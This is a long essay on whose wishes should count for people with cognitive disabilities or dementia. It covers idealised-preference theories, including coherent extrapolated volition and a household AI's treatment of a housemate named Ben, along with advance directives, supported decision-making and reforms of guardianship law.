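crazy88 and the co-author respond with an idea inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI could simulate many versions of a person, each developing along a different path, and let them vote and bargain like members of a parliament. No member would have to live every life, and disagreement between them would be expected. The result might be good enough for an AI that is trying to estimate what someone values, even if it couldn't serve as a definition of that person's good. However, someone would have to choose the members. If most of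 the possible paths led to madness, a random selection would produce a mad parliament.

Rosati's arguments apply to advisers who know everything about a person's options. Norlin suggests a simpler way to avoid these arguments, which is to consider what people would want if they knew everything they were capable of knowing. For Ben, this would mean teaching his model everything he could learn without changing his abilities.

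Another of Sobel's objections is especially worrying in Ben's case. An adviser used to much greater abilities might see Ben's life as most people see the prospect of severe brain damage, and conclude that he would be better off dead, even though Ben is looking forward to Friday's film. The parliament might not prevent this, because all its members could share the prejudice.

A comment on *ideal advisor theories and personal cev*, apparently by Yudkowsky, attributes the problem to people's habit of judging outcomes as gains or losses from their own position. Losses typically feel about twice as bad as equal gains feel good. An AI could remove this habit from the adviser and give it an accurate model of how Ben experiences his daily life. Another commenter argues that an adviser who thought so little of someone's life would recommend raising that person's abilities, not ending their life. That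 recommendation is less alarming, but Ben asked the AI about a dog, and he may not want his disability removed.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposed idealising the wishes of all humankind. His essay concerns a future AI far more intelligent than people, and describes what it should aim for without explaining how to build it. The AI would predict what people would want after four changes, which together he calls extrapolation:

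- They know more, as Fred would if he knew where the diamond was.
- They think faster or better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might, after another week's thought, prefer a simpler way.
- They are closer to the people they wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI would leave out his wish to kill.
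- They have grown up further together, so the AI models how people influence one another instead of extrapolating each person alone.

The AI would act where the resulting wishes agree. Its first task would be to work out what kind of system people would want in its place, so that the programmers' mistakes needn't be permanent. Yudkowsky thought programmers deserved no bigger vote than anyone else. But programmers would still have to make the starting choices Baum describes and decide what counts as thinking better.

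Yudkowsky measures an extrapolation's distance by how hard it would be to explain to the actual person. At a short distance, people would readily agree once it was explained. At a medium distance, they would agree only after a long education. At a long distance, they would find their own extrapolated wishes incomprehensible. He also distinguishes spread, which is how unpredictable the result is, from muddle, which is how much a person's extrapolated wishes contradict one another.

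In his scheme, all of these affect how much influence a person's wishes have. A weak, muddled preference shared by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. This resembles the effect of β, except that the AI looks for contradictions after improving people's reasoning. Ben's wishes would lose no influence because of confusion that the extrapolation cleared up. But if the AI had to extrapolate much further for him than for Ana, his wishes would probably have more distance and spread, and therefore less influence on the result.

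The less certain a prediction of what people would want, and the harder that wish is for them to understand now, the less it should count, and a "yes" should lose weight faster than a "no". If people's distant future selves would probably adore cheesecake for reasons nobody can understand now, the AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop anyone from destroying all of it. Yudkowsky later added a note to the essay saying that he no longer wanted to fix these rules in advance, because they might make the original design too hard to change.

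He also considers infants and people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease. If the AI extrapolated each of them separately, it might find that they lacked the moral and social complexity to want what others would call rescue. An infant might develop into a very intelligent being that was nothing like a human adult. This is one reason he prefers to start from humanity's combined wishes, which could require such minds to develop in a certain direction. He says the right answer isn't obvious. Starting from combined wishes would mean that other people's idealised wishes could determine whether someone like Ben had to change.

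Yudkowsky is much more cautious about what people may do to one another. He thinks people are bad at predicting what their friends would want and too fond of interfering for their friends' own good. So a helpful friend shouldn't go beyond what the other person would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A household AI that has watched Ben shop for a few months is closer to a fallible friend than to a superintelligence, so it should follow the same rule.

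### Simulating an informed public

A more modest form of idealisation needs only a survey and some statistics. The political scientist Scott Althaus has used it to estimate what the American public would think if everyone were well informed about politics. The method has three steps:

1. Researchers ask people for their opinions on policies, test their knowledge of politics, and record characteristics such as age, sex and income.
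2. They fit an equation that predicts each opinion from knowledge and the other characteristics. It lets knowledge have different effects on different groups, so learning more might move rich and poor people in opposite directions.
3. They give everyone the top knowledge score, leave the other characteristics alone, and add up the opinions that the equation now predicts.

Althaus found that the simulated public was more progressive than the real one on some issues and more conservative on others. This shows that the effects of ignorance don't cancel out in a large population, as random mistakes would.

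Everyone counts once in the simulated total, but people's actual answers influence it very unequally. Suppose a council asks 300 residents whether they want a dog park. Support is 60 per cent among the hundred who know least about local politics, 50 per cent among the hundred who know a moderate amount, and 40 per cent among the hundred who know most, so half the residents want the park. If a researcher fits a straight line to these figures and gives everyone the top knowledge score, simulated support is 40 per cent.

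Now suppose that support in the least informed group rises to 72 per cent. Real support goes up to 54 per cent, but simulated support falls to 38, because the line now slopes down more steeply towards the best-informed residents. In effect, the least informed group's answers have a weight of −1/6, the middle group's 1/3 and the best-informed group's 5/6. The same thing can happen in Althaus's more complicated equations, so the people whose opinions the method is meant to improve can push the result away from what they say they want.

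The method also assumes that poorly informed people would come to think like well-informed people who share their recorded characteristics. As Ingham and Wiens's example of the partisans showed, people who follow politics may differ from others in ways that learning wouldn't change. If the survey didn't record disability, Ben's simulated opinion would come mostly from men of his age and income who weren't disabled. If it did, there might be nobody with a disability like his near the top of the knowledge scale, and his simulated opinion would then be a guess about people nobody had surveyed.

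### Equal votes for rewritten answers

The same inequality can arise in a household where everyone has one vote. Suppose the AI asks each housemate 20 yes-or-no questions and replaces their answers with idealised ones, changing one of Ana's answers and ten of Ben's. Ana's vote still matches her own answers on 19 questions. Ben's matches his on only ten, the same number that random answers would match on average.

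Some of those changes may be welcome. If Ben gave six of the answers because he wrongly thought a dog would have to sleep in his room, he would probably be glad that the AI had noticed. The other four changes are more troubling if the AI made them because it assumed that someone who reasoned better would save more money and see fewer films.

The changes may also be biased in one direction. If the AI learned what good reasoning looks like from people like Ana, the idealised Ben may sound more like her. Ana would then have something close to a second vote, much as she would if she were Ben's guardian and voted for him.

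A defender of idealisation could compare it to glasses. People with poorer eyesight need stronger lenses, and nobody calls that unequal treatment. The comparison works best for corrections that the person can inspect and refuse, because glasses help people see for themselves, and people can take them off if the world looks wrong.

### Margo and Dworkin's case for the earlier self

People with dementia raise a different question, because many of them once had the abilities that we would otherwise have to imagine when idealising their values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their cases depend on how much authority an earlier self has over a later one.

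The best-known example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Andrew Firlik met when he was a medical student. According to *Advance Directives*, she painted the same picture every day, read her mystery novel in seemingly random order, and didn't appear to remember people's names. Firlik was struck by how happy she was.

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when Margo could still make such decisions, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's disease. In his example, she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her doctors have to decide whether to follow the document even though she is enjoying her painting.

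Dworkin argues that both Margo's well-being and her autonomy, meaning her control over her own life, favour following the document. His argument about well-being relies on a distinction that Franklin-Hall (2024) explains in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. People have experiential interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and critical interests in things they think make a life genuinely good, such as achievement, close relationships and living up to their ideals. Margo's painting serves her experiential interests. But if she thought years of dependence would spoil the life she had tried to lead, those years could harm her critical interests without her noticing.

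On Dworkin's view, forming critical interests requires a sense of one's life as a whole. Someone who has lost that sense can't replace old convictions with new ones, so the old ones still apply. He similarly argues that people should decide for themselves so that they can live by their own character and convictions, and that Margo last exercised her ability to do this when she signed the document.

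This conclusion is in some tension with another of Dworkin's ideas, that nothing can improve a life in the critical sense unless the person living it endorses it. Otherwise paternalists could improve people's lives by forcing good things on them. Yet Margo can no longer endorse, or even understand, the ideal she would die for. Dworkin can answer that the ideal is hers because she once endorsed it, but this assumes that past endorsement is enough, which his critics deny.

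### Dresser's reply

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser thinks the doctors should judge Margo's interests by her present condition. On her view, people can have an interest in something only while they can still care about it. Privacy and dignity matter to most adults, but Dresser calls it "nonsense" to claim that they affect the well-being of many patients with severely damaged minds. Margo enjoys her days and antibiotics would give her more of them, so she has an interest in treatment whether or not she values or plans anything.

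Dresser has also raised the possibility that dementia can change people so much that the patient is no longer the person who signed the advance directive. In that case, following it would let one person refuse treatment for another. Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on a disputed theory of identity. Many people with dementia have lost some of their old values but keep enough of their memory and personality to be clearly the same person.

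The earlier Margo may also have been poorly informed. Many people imagine dementia as years of fear and misery, and she may have signed the document without knowing that she could be happy. By Sobel's reasoning, she would then have been refusing a future she had imagined wrongly. Someone could therefore ask what she would have written had she foreseen the painting and the mystery novel. She might have torn up the document, or she might have found the thought of being happy in that way even worse than the misery she had imagined.

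### Jaworska on the capacity to value

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska (1999) accepts much of Dworkin's theory but disputes his claim that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests. According to Franklin-Hall's summary, Jaworska thinks people value something if they can say a little about why it is good and recognise that better reasons could change their minds. They also tend to feel pride when they live up to it and shame when they don't. They don't need a view of their whole life, and what they value can be as local as being polite to a visitor.

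By this standard, many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease are still valuers. Their values may have changed since they were healthy, but other people's values change too. Jaworska thinks their present values should guide what others do for them.

She also separates valuing from planning. A man with dementia might badly want a new truck and also want his grandchildren to be financially secure, but not see that the truck would use up the money meant for them. Someone who respects his values could do the planning he can't, which might mean talking him out of the truck. This overrides one of his wishes for the sake of something he cares about now, without relying on what he cared about ten years ago.

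In later work, Jaworska lowered the threshold from valuing to caring. Caring about something means having strong, lasting and connected feelings about it, such as delight when a grandchild arrives and worry when she is late. People can care without judging that anything is good, and without feeling pride or shame. Jaworska would turn to someone's earlier values only when they have lost the ability to care.

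Her answer therefore depends on what painting means to Margo. If Margo is proud of her pictures, or would be upset for days without her paints, her present outlook should guide the decision, and it gives no reason to withhold antibiotics. If she picks up the brush only because it is in front of her, and nothing else matters to her for longer than a moment, the document should guide the decision instead. Firlik gives too few details to settle which is true, though someone who knew Margo well might be able to tell.

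Jaworska's theory has the odd result that a contented patient who can still care about things gets treated, while an equally contented patient who can't may be left to die because of an old advance directive. The theory can explain the difference, but it makes a patient's survival depend on a psychological boundary that would be very hard to find in practice.

### Losing a value and giving it up

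Franklin-Hall doubts that a person's earlier values should regain authority all at once when their cognitive capacity falls below a threshold. If past values have authority, it is unclear why they don't count for healthy people or, if they have none, why cognitive decline should give them any.

He proposes considering each value separately. People give up a value when they drop it while still able to understand what it was and why it mattered. If they have lost that ability, they haven't changed their minds, and the old value is still their last real judgment. It can then count alongside the simpler things they enjoy now.

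He imagines everyday cases to keep questions of life and death from distorting the issue. Mr Amato, who lives contentedly in a care home, walks around half-dressed and doesn't mind. He used to think modesty was essential to a dignified life. Ms Bell gives heirlooms to her neighbours and loves doing it, though keeping them in the family once meant a lot to her.

On Dresser's view, neither is harmed, since they no longer care about modesty or heirlooms. Jaworska would follow Ms Bell's present wishes, because she clearly still cares about making people happy. Franklin-Hall thinks it matters whether Ms Bell could still see the point of keeping the heirlooms. When her daughter reminds her, she makes a joke and changes the subject, which could mean that she no longer understands or that she would rather not argue.

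His view makes it harder for people with dementia than for anyone else to change their minds. A healthy woman could give away the family silver on a whim, and it would count as her decision because she was capable of thinking about it. But Ms Bell's old value would still count just as much even if she found joy in giving every day for a year.

Still, his approach explains why it should matter how much the present person would lose. A carer can respect the man Mr Amato was by doing up his buttons, without spoiling his afternoon. Following Margo's document would take away everything she now enjoys. Franklin-Hall doesn't claim to settle such cases, but treating her seems right, unless there is good evidence that she foresaw a happy dementia and refused treatment anyway. Even then, the case for following her document is weaker than the case for doing up Mr Amato's buttons.

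*Advance Directives* tries to avoid the conflict between autonomy and welfare by having doctors and relatives ask which wishes are authentic, meaning roughly those the person doesn't feel alienated from. This doesn't seem to settle the dispute, because the earlier Margo might have felt alienated from the life the present Margo enjoys, and someone would still have to decide whose feelings count.

### Who can tell when a replacement is wrong

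Idealisation corrects for things a person never knew or never worked out, while an earlier self can supply convictions and foresight that the person has since lost. The earlier self has the advantage of having existed, so claims about it can be checked. Margo could have left letters as well as the document, and her friends could say what she was like. The idealised Ben has never existed, so if the AI gives him a taste that the real Ben would never have acquired, there is no record to check it against.

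The AI's predictions about what Ben would want are harder to check when they assume bigger changes in him. If it predicts that he will stop wanting a dog once he knows about the walks, Ana can take him on a few and the AI can ask him again. The AI can't test a prediction about what he would want with twice his reasoning ability, because nobody can give him that ability.

When a person's earlier values are used, relatives and doctors usually do the checking, and they may have interests of their own. Ms Bell's daughter, for example, might protect heirlooms in her mother's name that she would later inherit, although Franklin-Hall imagines that she doesn't much want them. An AI that has learned from someone for decades would face the same choice between old and new values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what aligning an AI with one person means once that person's preferences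 change.

Yudkowsky considered having a tolerant and broad-minded person, whom he calls the Last Judge, look at what his AI would bring about and answer yes or no. The judge could stop the AI but couldn't steer it. In the house, Ben could judge the answer that would replace his own. The AI would show him the answer it meant to count as his, explain the reasons as simply as it could, and use his original answer if he said no. This protects people who can recognise that something is wrong, but it would do little for Margo, who might never know that her doctors had withheld the antibiotics.

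## Supported decision-making and the disability convention

An idealised Ben would know what a vet charges and what it is like to walk a dog in the rain, and the real Ben could learn both if someone took the time to show him. In supported decision-making, people keep the power to decide and get help understanding the options, choosing between them and communicating their choice.

Most people already make decisions with help from others. In *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, the legal scholar Nina Kohn (2021) calls supported decision-making a new label for a nearly universal experience, and notes that investment advisers and career counsellors make a living from it. She quotes Elyn Saks, a law professor who has schizophrenia. When Saks's 15-day emergency commitment to hospital ran out, she thought she should contest any further detention. Her father, who is also a lawyer, urged her to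 stay as a voluntary patient, and she now thinks he was right. His reason was that she would otherwise probably have to declare a commitment every time she applied to practise law.

Saks made the decision, but she might have decided differently without her father. A law on support therefore has to distinguish help from control, and it also has to deal with people who cannot decide however much help they get. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities is the main attempt to set such rules worldwide.

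### The five paragraphs of Article 12

The UN General Assembly adopted the convention in 2006, and 182 parties had joined it by May 2021, according to Loper and Petersen (2021), in *Legal Capacity and the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities*. The United States has not ratified it. The text of Article 12 appears in the International Disability Alliance's *IDA’s Compilation of CRPD Committee’s Concluding Observations* (2025). In summary:

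1. People with disabilities have the right to recognition everywhere as persons before the law.
2. They have legal capacity on an equal basis with others in all areas of life.
3. States must give them access to the support they may need to exercise it.
4. States must provide safeguards against abuse. Any measure must respect the person's rights, will and preferences, be free of conflicts of interest and undue influence, fit the person's circumstances, and last as short a time as possible. An independent authority or court must review it regularly.
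5. States must protect their equal right to own and inherit property, control their own money and borrow.

Much of the dispute is about paragraph 2 because the drafters did not define "legal capacity". A guardian who controls Ben's money leaves him the owner of his savings but takes away his power to spend them. Whether paragraph 2 allows that depends on whether "legal capacity" includes acting on rights as well as holding them.

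Loper and Petersen report that Article 12 was controversial during the drafting, and that the final text neither endorses nor prohibits substituted decision-making. Both sides can find support in it. The article requires measures to last for the shortest time possible and to be reviewed regularly by an independent authority or court. These limits make sense when someone takes over a person's decisions, but not when a friend explains contracts to Ben. This suggests the drafters expected some substituted decision-making to remain. However, Article 12 never mentions best interests, the standard the convention uses for children in Article 7, which suggests the drafters wanted a different standard for adults.

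### How the UN committee reads it

The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the convention, interpreted paragraph 2 in its first general comment in 2014. It read the paragraph as covering both holding rights and acting on them, and as applying to everyone simply because they are human. On this view, Ben's cognitive capacity affects how much help the state owes him but not whether his decision counts.

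The committee rejects the functional test of mental capacity for two reasons. The first is that assessors apply it in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities. The second is that it relies on assessors accurately judging how another person's mind works, and people who fail the test lose a basic right.

The first reason is a strong objection to a law under which only people with an impairment can fail the assessment. The second proves less than it seems to, because if an assessor can't tell whether Ben understands the vet's bill, a supporter may be just as unable to tell what he wants. But a supporter who misreads Ben can hear his objection and try again, whereas an assessor who wrongly fails him gives other people a reason to disregard his objections.

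The committee says states must therefore abolish guardianship and may not keep it alongside a new system of support. It describes the systems it wants to end as ones that remove a person's legal capacity, even for one decision, let someone else appoint a substitute decision-maker against the person's will, and have the substitute decide according to what seems objectively best for the person. States can still restrict legal capacity for reasons that apply to everybody, such as bankruptcy.

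Support must be available at little or no cost and without a capacity test, however much of it a person needs. People may refuse it or end it at any time. The committee also treats these requirements as immediate duties, which a state can't postpone or avoid by citing cost.

When nobody can find out what a person wants, even after significant efforts, the committee replaces best interests with the "best interpretation of will and preferences". If a woman were unconscious after a car crash, for example, her doctors would ask what her past words and conduct suggest she would choose, not which treatment would be best for her.

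This is close to substituted judgment, but it suits Ben better because an interpreter can rely on what he enjoys and avoids now.

### One supported decision from start to finish

Suppose the housemates have agreed that Ben may keep a dog if he pays for it. He can now decide for himself whether to adopt one. The shelter has two dogs, an elderly terrier named Biscuit and a young sheepdog named Duke.

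Ben first thinks of asking Carla for help, because she is patient. But Carla is allergic to dogs, so she would be better off if he didn't get one. He can still ask her to read him the forms, but he chooses his sister Rosa to help with the decision itself and his friend Tom from the film club to give a second opinion. Kohn notes that people can have one supporter, a group that works together, or different supporters for different kinds of decision. Having several also makes a person less isolated and so harder to exploit.

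Ben and Rosa talk about what kind of help he wants and write it down. Rosa may look at his bank statements and explain them, but she may not sign anything for him, and he can end the arrangement whenever he likes. They don't have to put this in writing, but the conversation gives Ben a chance to say that he hates it when Rosa finishes his sentences.

Rosa then explains the options. She expresses each dog's costs as cinema trips and takes Ben to walk both dogs, once in the rain. She includes the option of getting no dog, and she doesn't always describe Biscuit first. Even so, she influences him. Kohn points out that supporters who don't want to steer a decision still affect it through their judgments about which facts are relevant and which options are realistic.

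Ben wants Duke. Rosa tells him she thinks Biscuit would be much less work and explains why. Then she asks him to describe a week with Duke, and he talks about walks before breakfast and going to fewer films. If he had left out the walks, she would have explained them again but still left the decision to him. When she asks why he prefers Duke, he says, "He looks at me," and he doesn't need a better reason. Choosing Duke may turn out to be a mistake, but the committee's safeguards have to respect Ben's right to take risks and make mistakes.

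A week later Ben still wants Duke, so they record the decision on one page, with a photograph. It gives the date, the costs Rosa explained, Ben's choice in his own words, and Rosa's preference for Biscuit. Her disagreement is worth recording because it is good evidence that the choice was his.

The shelter now has to accept it. Its staff may fear that the contract won't hold, or that Rosa talked Ben into it. The committee wants third parties to be able to check who a supporter is, and to challenge one who isn't following the person's will. The simplest check is for staff to talk to Ben before he signs, partly without Rosa if he is comfortable with that. In a country with a functional test, the shelter could still argue that he lacks the capacity to make the contract, but on the committee's reading of Article 12, it could not refuse him for that reason.

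The committee identifies undue influence by signs of fear, aggression, threat, deception or manipulation. It would have been a threat for Rosa to tell Ben that she would stop visiting if he adopted Duke, and deception to invent a story about Duke biting someone. A sister who sighs every time he mentions the sheepdog is harder to classify. Tom could help by asking Ben from time to time whether he is still happy with Rosa's support. Ben has the right to end that support, but this right protects him less if Rosa is his only visitor.

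### Supporters who steer

Kohn studied what happened when US states wrote supported decision-making into law. Texas was the first, in 2015, and by March 2021 ten states and the District of Columbia had formally recognized support agreements. More than half of the states have now adopted supported decision-making as an alternative to guardianship, according to the New Mexico Aging and Long-Term Services Department's *Governor signs Supported Decision-Making Act*.

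Kohn argues that most of the early laws gave new powers to supporters and hardly any new rights to the people they support. In Alaska, Delaware and Nevada, a supporter could enforce a person's decision without involving that person. She imagines a man who quarrels with a friend and tells his supporter that he doesn't want to see the friend again. The supporter, who never liked the friend, blocks the phone number and forbids visits. The man and his friend might otherwise have made up within a week. A supporter could also keep raising the subject until the man gave the answer the supporter wanted, and then never raise it again.

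A record of a decision can become a way of controlling someone when the supporter's own preference counts as that person's. This is a good reason to make recorded decisions easy to reverse and to have the person take part each time someone acts on them.

Other provisions made the problem worse. Many of the laws protected banks and doctors who relied on a support agreement in good faith, which gave them little reason to question a suspicious instruction. In Alaska, a person who wanted to end an agreement needed two witnesses or a notary. North Dakota protected supporters from claims of ordinary negligence. Texas did better by requiring supporters to be loyal and avoid conflicts of interest. One woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn that she opposed a proposed law in her state because she feared doctors would stop listening to her unless she brought a supporter.

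Advocates of formal agreements reasonably reply that banks and doctors worry about being sued, so without legal protection they may refuse to deal with a disabled customer or patient at all. Advocates also point out that guardians can steer people too, and have far more power to do it. But neither point explains why supporters need the power to act alone. Kohn would instead forbid courts from taking away decisions that a person could make with help, and expand access to that help.

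The New Zealand Law Commission's *Review of Adult Decision-Making Capacity Law* (2026) takes a similar approach. It recommends a new role of formal supporter, who could obtain information from bodies such as banks and care homes but could not make or communicate a decision on someone's behalf. That limit would prevent the supporter in Kohn's example from phoning the friend. It could be awkward for a man whose speech only his sister understands, because interpreting his decision is almost the same act as communicating it for him. A second person who has learned to understand him would protect him better than barring his sister from communicating his decisions.

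### Trials and pilot projects

There is much less evidence about supported decision-making than the number of new laws suggests. Kohn, Jeremy Blumenthal and Amy Campbell reviewed the research in 2013 and found too little to show whether support avoids the problems of guardianship. In a 2017 article, Christine Bigby and colleagues reviewed Australian pilot projects from 2010 to 2015. Participants often reported more confidence and control, but the projects were small, and some struggled to find supporters for people who had nobody suitable. People who volunteer for a pilot and already have a willing friend are also likely to do better than average.

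The best-designed trials test a narrower kind of support for people with severe mental illness. To make a joint crisis plan, a patient and the care team meet with an independent facilitator, and the patient writes down what should happen in a future crisis. Claire Henderson and colleagues (2004) randomly assigned 160 people in England to make a plan or receive ordinary care. Over 15 months, doctors used compulsory powers on 13 per cent of those with a plan and 27 per cent of those receiving ordinary care.

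A larger trial by Graham Thornicroft and colleagues (2013) did not confirm this. They followed 569 people for 18 months and found rates of 18 and 20 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also found signs that some sites had not fully carried out the plans and had folded them into routine meetings where patients' wishes got little attention. The method may work only when staff take it seriously, or the first result may have been partly luck.

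Neither trial measured whether people's decisions came closer to what they wanted, which is the main purpose of support. A patient could avoid compulsory treatment by agreeing to everything. The results also don't show how well support works for people with an intellectual disability or dementia.

Kohn warns that writers often compare guardianship as courts practise it with supported decision-making as it ought to be. The fair comparison is between ordinary guardians and ordinary supporters, and hardly anyone has made it. She also cites research showing that people who feel in control of their lives tend to have better mental and physical health. That supports giving people a say even when their decisions don't improve.

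### What four countries abolished and kept

Peru, Colombia, Spain and Ireland have changed their laws since the convention, and each kept some way for one person to act for another.

| Reform | Abolished | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Peru (2018) | Guardianship based on disability | Court-appointed support for people who cannot express their will |
| Colombia (2019) | Guardianship for adults with disabilities | Court-appointed support, including someone to act for people who cannot express their will |
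| Spain (2021) | Declarations of incapacity and full guardianship for adults | Court-appointed curators, who may decide for a person in exceptional cases |
| Ireland (2015 Act, in full operation from 2023) | Wardship, in stages | A functional capacity test and court-appointed representatives |

Peru and Colombia went furthest, since an adult there no longer loses legal capacity by failing a test of reasoning. In Colombia, people can make a support agreement for up to five years before a notary or at a conciliation centre. Judges in both countries can still appoint a "support" for a person who cannot express any wishes. The appointee must interpret the person's will, but this means someone else still makes the decision. Peru also kept guardianship for some people without a disability, such as spendthrifts, which avoids singling out disabled people but does not make legal capacity universal.

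In Spain, curators normally help people make their own decisions. A curator who has to decide for someone must try to reach the decision that person would have made, using their history, beliefs and values. In September 2021, five days after the law abolishing the declaration of incapacity took effect, Spain's Supreme Court considered the case of a man whose compulsive hoarding had filled his home with rubbish. He didn't want help. The judges held that paying attention to his wishes did not mean always following them, and they upheld an order for help with cleaning and medical care. They thought leaving him alone would abandon him to a disorder he didn't recognise. Even under the new law, they treated his lack of insight as a reason to override his wishes.

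Ireland kept more of the old approach. Under its law, a person may appoint an assistant who explains and advises, or a co-decision-maker who must agree to each decision. If neither is enough and the person fails the functional test, a court can appoint a decision-making representative. Loper and Petersen present this law as a possible model for places such as Hong Kong, where they think only gradual change is politically possible.

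The Irish law is also ending wardship, a system in which a court took control of all of a person's affairs. Judges had three years from April 2023 to review every adult ward and decide what should replace wardship in each case. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Irish parliament had to pass an amending law on 31 March 2026 because a significant number of cases would miss the deadline.

New Zealand is likely to follow a similar path. Its Law Commission made 175 recommendations in January 2026, including a single functional test and court-appointed representatives. An assessor would judge people's capacity with the support they actually have. This is realistic, but it means Ben might pass with Rosa beside him and fail if she moved abroad. Representatives would have to centre decisions on the person's wishes and values. A court could appoint one only if nothing less restrictive would do, and if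 either the appointment would promote those wishes and values or there were a material risk of significant harm.

One recommendation seems to work against the purpose of support, because a formal supporter would have to stop acting once the person lost the capacity needed to appoint one. People could therefore lose their chosen supporter just when they needed the most help. The UN committee wanted to prevent this by separating support from capacity tests.

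The New Zealand Government's *Government Response to Law Commission Report* (2026) accepts in principle that the current law needs replacing, but leaves the substantive work to the next parliamentary term. The New Zealand Law Commission welcomed the response in August in *Law Commission welcomes Government response to review of adult decision-making capacity law* (2026).

### How Ava's wishes reached the court

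Ireland's new law requires judges to give effect to a person's will and preferences as far as practicable, so someone first has to tell the judge what those are. In October 2026 the Irish Supreme Court addressed this issue in *In the Matter of CNB*, its first judgment on the 2015 Act. The court had prioritised the appeal because the case raised issues of public importance, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court* (2026).

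The case concerned a woman the judges called Ava. She was born in 1996 and has schizophrenia, autism and a learning disability. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* recounts that she entered a psychiatric unit in Galway in 2017 and moved to a residential centre in County Meath in May 2022. Her mother objected that the centre was too far from her own home. In October 2022 a court made Ava a ward, despite opposition from her mother and half-sister.

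When the wardship was due to end, the General Solicitor, a public official responsible for Ava's affairs, instructed a lawyer in Ava's name. The lawyer took instructions only from the official, even on who should become Ava's representative. But according to her half-sister, Ava wanted her father in that role. The half-sister herself asked to make decisions about Ava's personal welfare. The High Court instead appointed someone from an official panel, with power over both welfare and property.

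Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, will and preferences before the Irish Supreme Court* (2026) reports that the half-sister appealed on the grounds that Ava had no independent representation and that the order was too broad. She argued that the judge had not identified particular decisions or considered whether different people should handle different ones.

Judge Niamh Hyland did not accept that Ava needed a separate lawyer. The law treats wards as lacking capacity in every area, including the capacity to instruct a lawyer, so only the General Solicitor could instruct one for her. The General Solicitor also had no interests of her own in the case. But Hyland held that the General Solicitor must ensure that Ava's will and preferences are ascertained, as far as possible, and put before the court. The court must also encourage Ava to take part, intervene in her life as little as possible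 and consider her family relationships. The Supreme Court found that the High Court had misapplied the Act's principles and sent the application back for a new hearing. Hyland blamed a failure to carry out the duties in the Act, not the system of representation.

The judgment gives Ava's wishes more protection, because an appeal can now succeed when nobody has properly conveyed them. It doesn't guarantee that her father will be appointed, since he might be unsuitable. But the court's reasoning about representation is uncomfortable, because it relies on the idea that a ward can't decide anything, which the Act is meant to replace. The court used that idea to explain why Ava could not have her own lawyer for the hearing that would end her wardship.

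An official who thinks the father is a bad choice also has to report fairly that Ava wants him. Many officials will do that well. But the failure came to light because Ava had a half-sister willing to go to the Supreme Court, and some wards have no such relative. If an independent person's only job were to tell the judge what Ava wanted, Ava would not need to understand litigation.

### Unconscious patients

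The most common objection to the UN committee's position is that some people can't decide anything, however good the support. An unconscious woman, for example, can't decide whether to have surgery. The New Zealand Law Commission concludes that support can't meet everyone's needs in every situation, and that others must sometimes decide for a person to protect that person's equality, dignity and autonomy.

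The committee says to follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences. This works well if she has told her family that she would accept almost any treatment to see her children grow up. It also protects her better than a pure best-interests test against a doctor who thinks he knows better. But it still requires a substitute decision-maker, because somebody has to interpret her wishes and then authorise the surgeon.

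Interpretation also needs evidence. If the woman has no known friends, papers or past, or has had a profound disability since birth and shows only comfort and distress, the interpreter has little evidence beyond what most people want. The interpretation will then be hard to distinguish from a judgment about her best interests, and the two standards are likely to lead to the same treatment. They differ most when a person's wishes are clear and other people think them unwise.

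### When will and preferences conflict

The convention requires respect for a person's "will and preferences" as though the two always agreed. Suppose Ben is saving for Duke's vaccinations and asks Rosa to keep his bank card on Fridays. On Friday he wants it back to buy everyone popcorn. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has proposed that a person's will is made up of deeply held, fairly stable values and commitments, while preferences can be passing inclinations. When the two conflict, the will should usually come first. On this view, Rosa should remind Ben of the vaccinations, and perhaps keep the card.

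This makes sense of many promises people make to themselves. But someone has to judge which of Ben's wishes belongs to his real will, and will do so by looking at how stable and coherent his wishes are. Szmukler's view therefore brings back part of the capacity test. It improves on that test because the person judging compares Ben's choice with his own values rather than with someone else's idea of a sensible purchase.

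The conflict is more serious when someone plans for a mental health crisis. The UN committee says that people should be able to state in advance what they want and decide when the statement takes effect. It also says that others must respect a person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder writes that her sister should take her to hospital if she stops sleeping and starts giving away her money. When that happens, she refuses to go. Her plan can then be carried out only by forcing her, but if others respect her refusal, the plan fails in the situation she wrote it for.

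The committee's text doesn't clearly settle this. A plan seems to deserve more weight if she wrote it after an earlier crisis, knew that she would probably object, and later said that she was glad to have been taken. Those facts show that she foresaw the conflict and wanted the plan followed despite her objection.

### Self-harm and rules that apply to everyone

Advance refusals of treatment raise the question of how far a state must let people endanger themselves. In July 2026 an Irish judge ruled that a mentally ill woman's advance directive refusing psychiatric treatment was invalid (*Mentally ill woman’s advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court*, The Irish Times, 2026). She had opposed treatment even if her life was at risk.

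The UN committee wants states to abolish forced psychiatric treatment. It argues there is no good evidence that it works, and that many patients describe deep and lasting trauma from it. Critics reply that a person in a short suicidal crisis may die before any supporter can help, and that many survivors are later glad someone stopped them.

A defender of the committee could allow emergency action under rules that don't mention disability. For example, a passer-by may pull anyone back from the edge of a bridge, whatever their diagnosis. Such rules permit a brief rescue, which gives the person time to talk to someone they trust, but they don't easily justify months of treatment.

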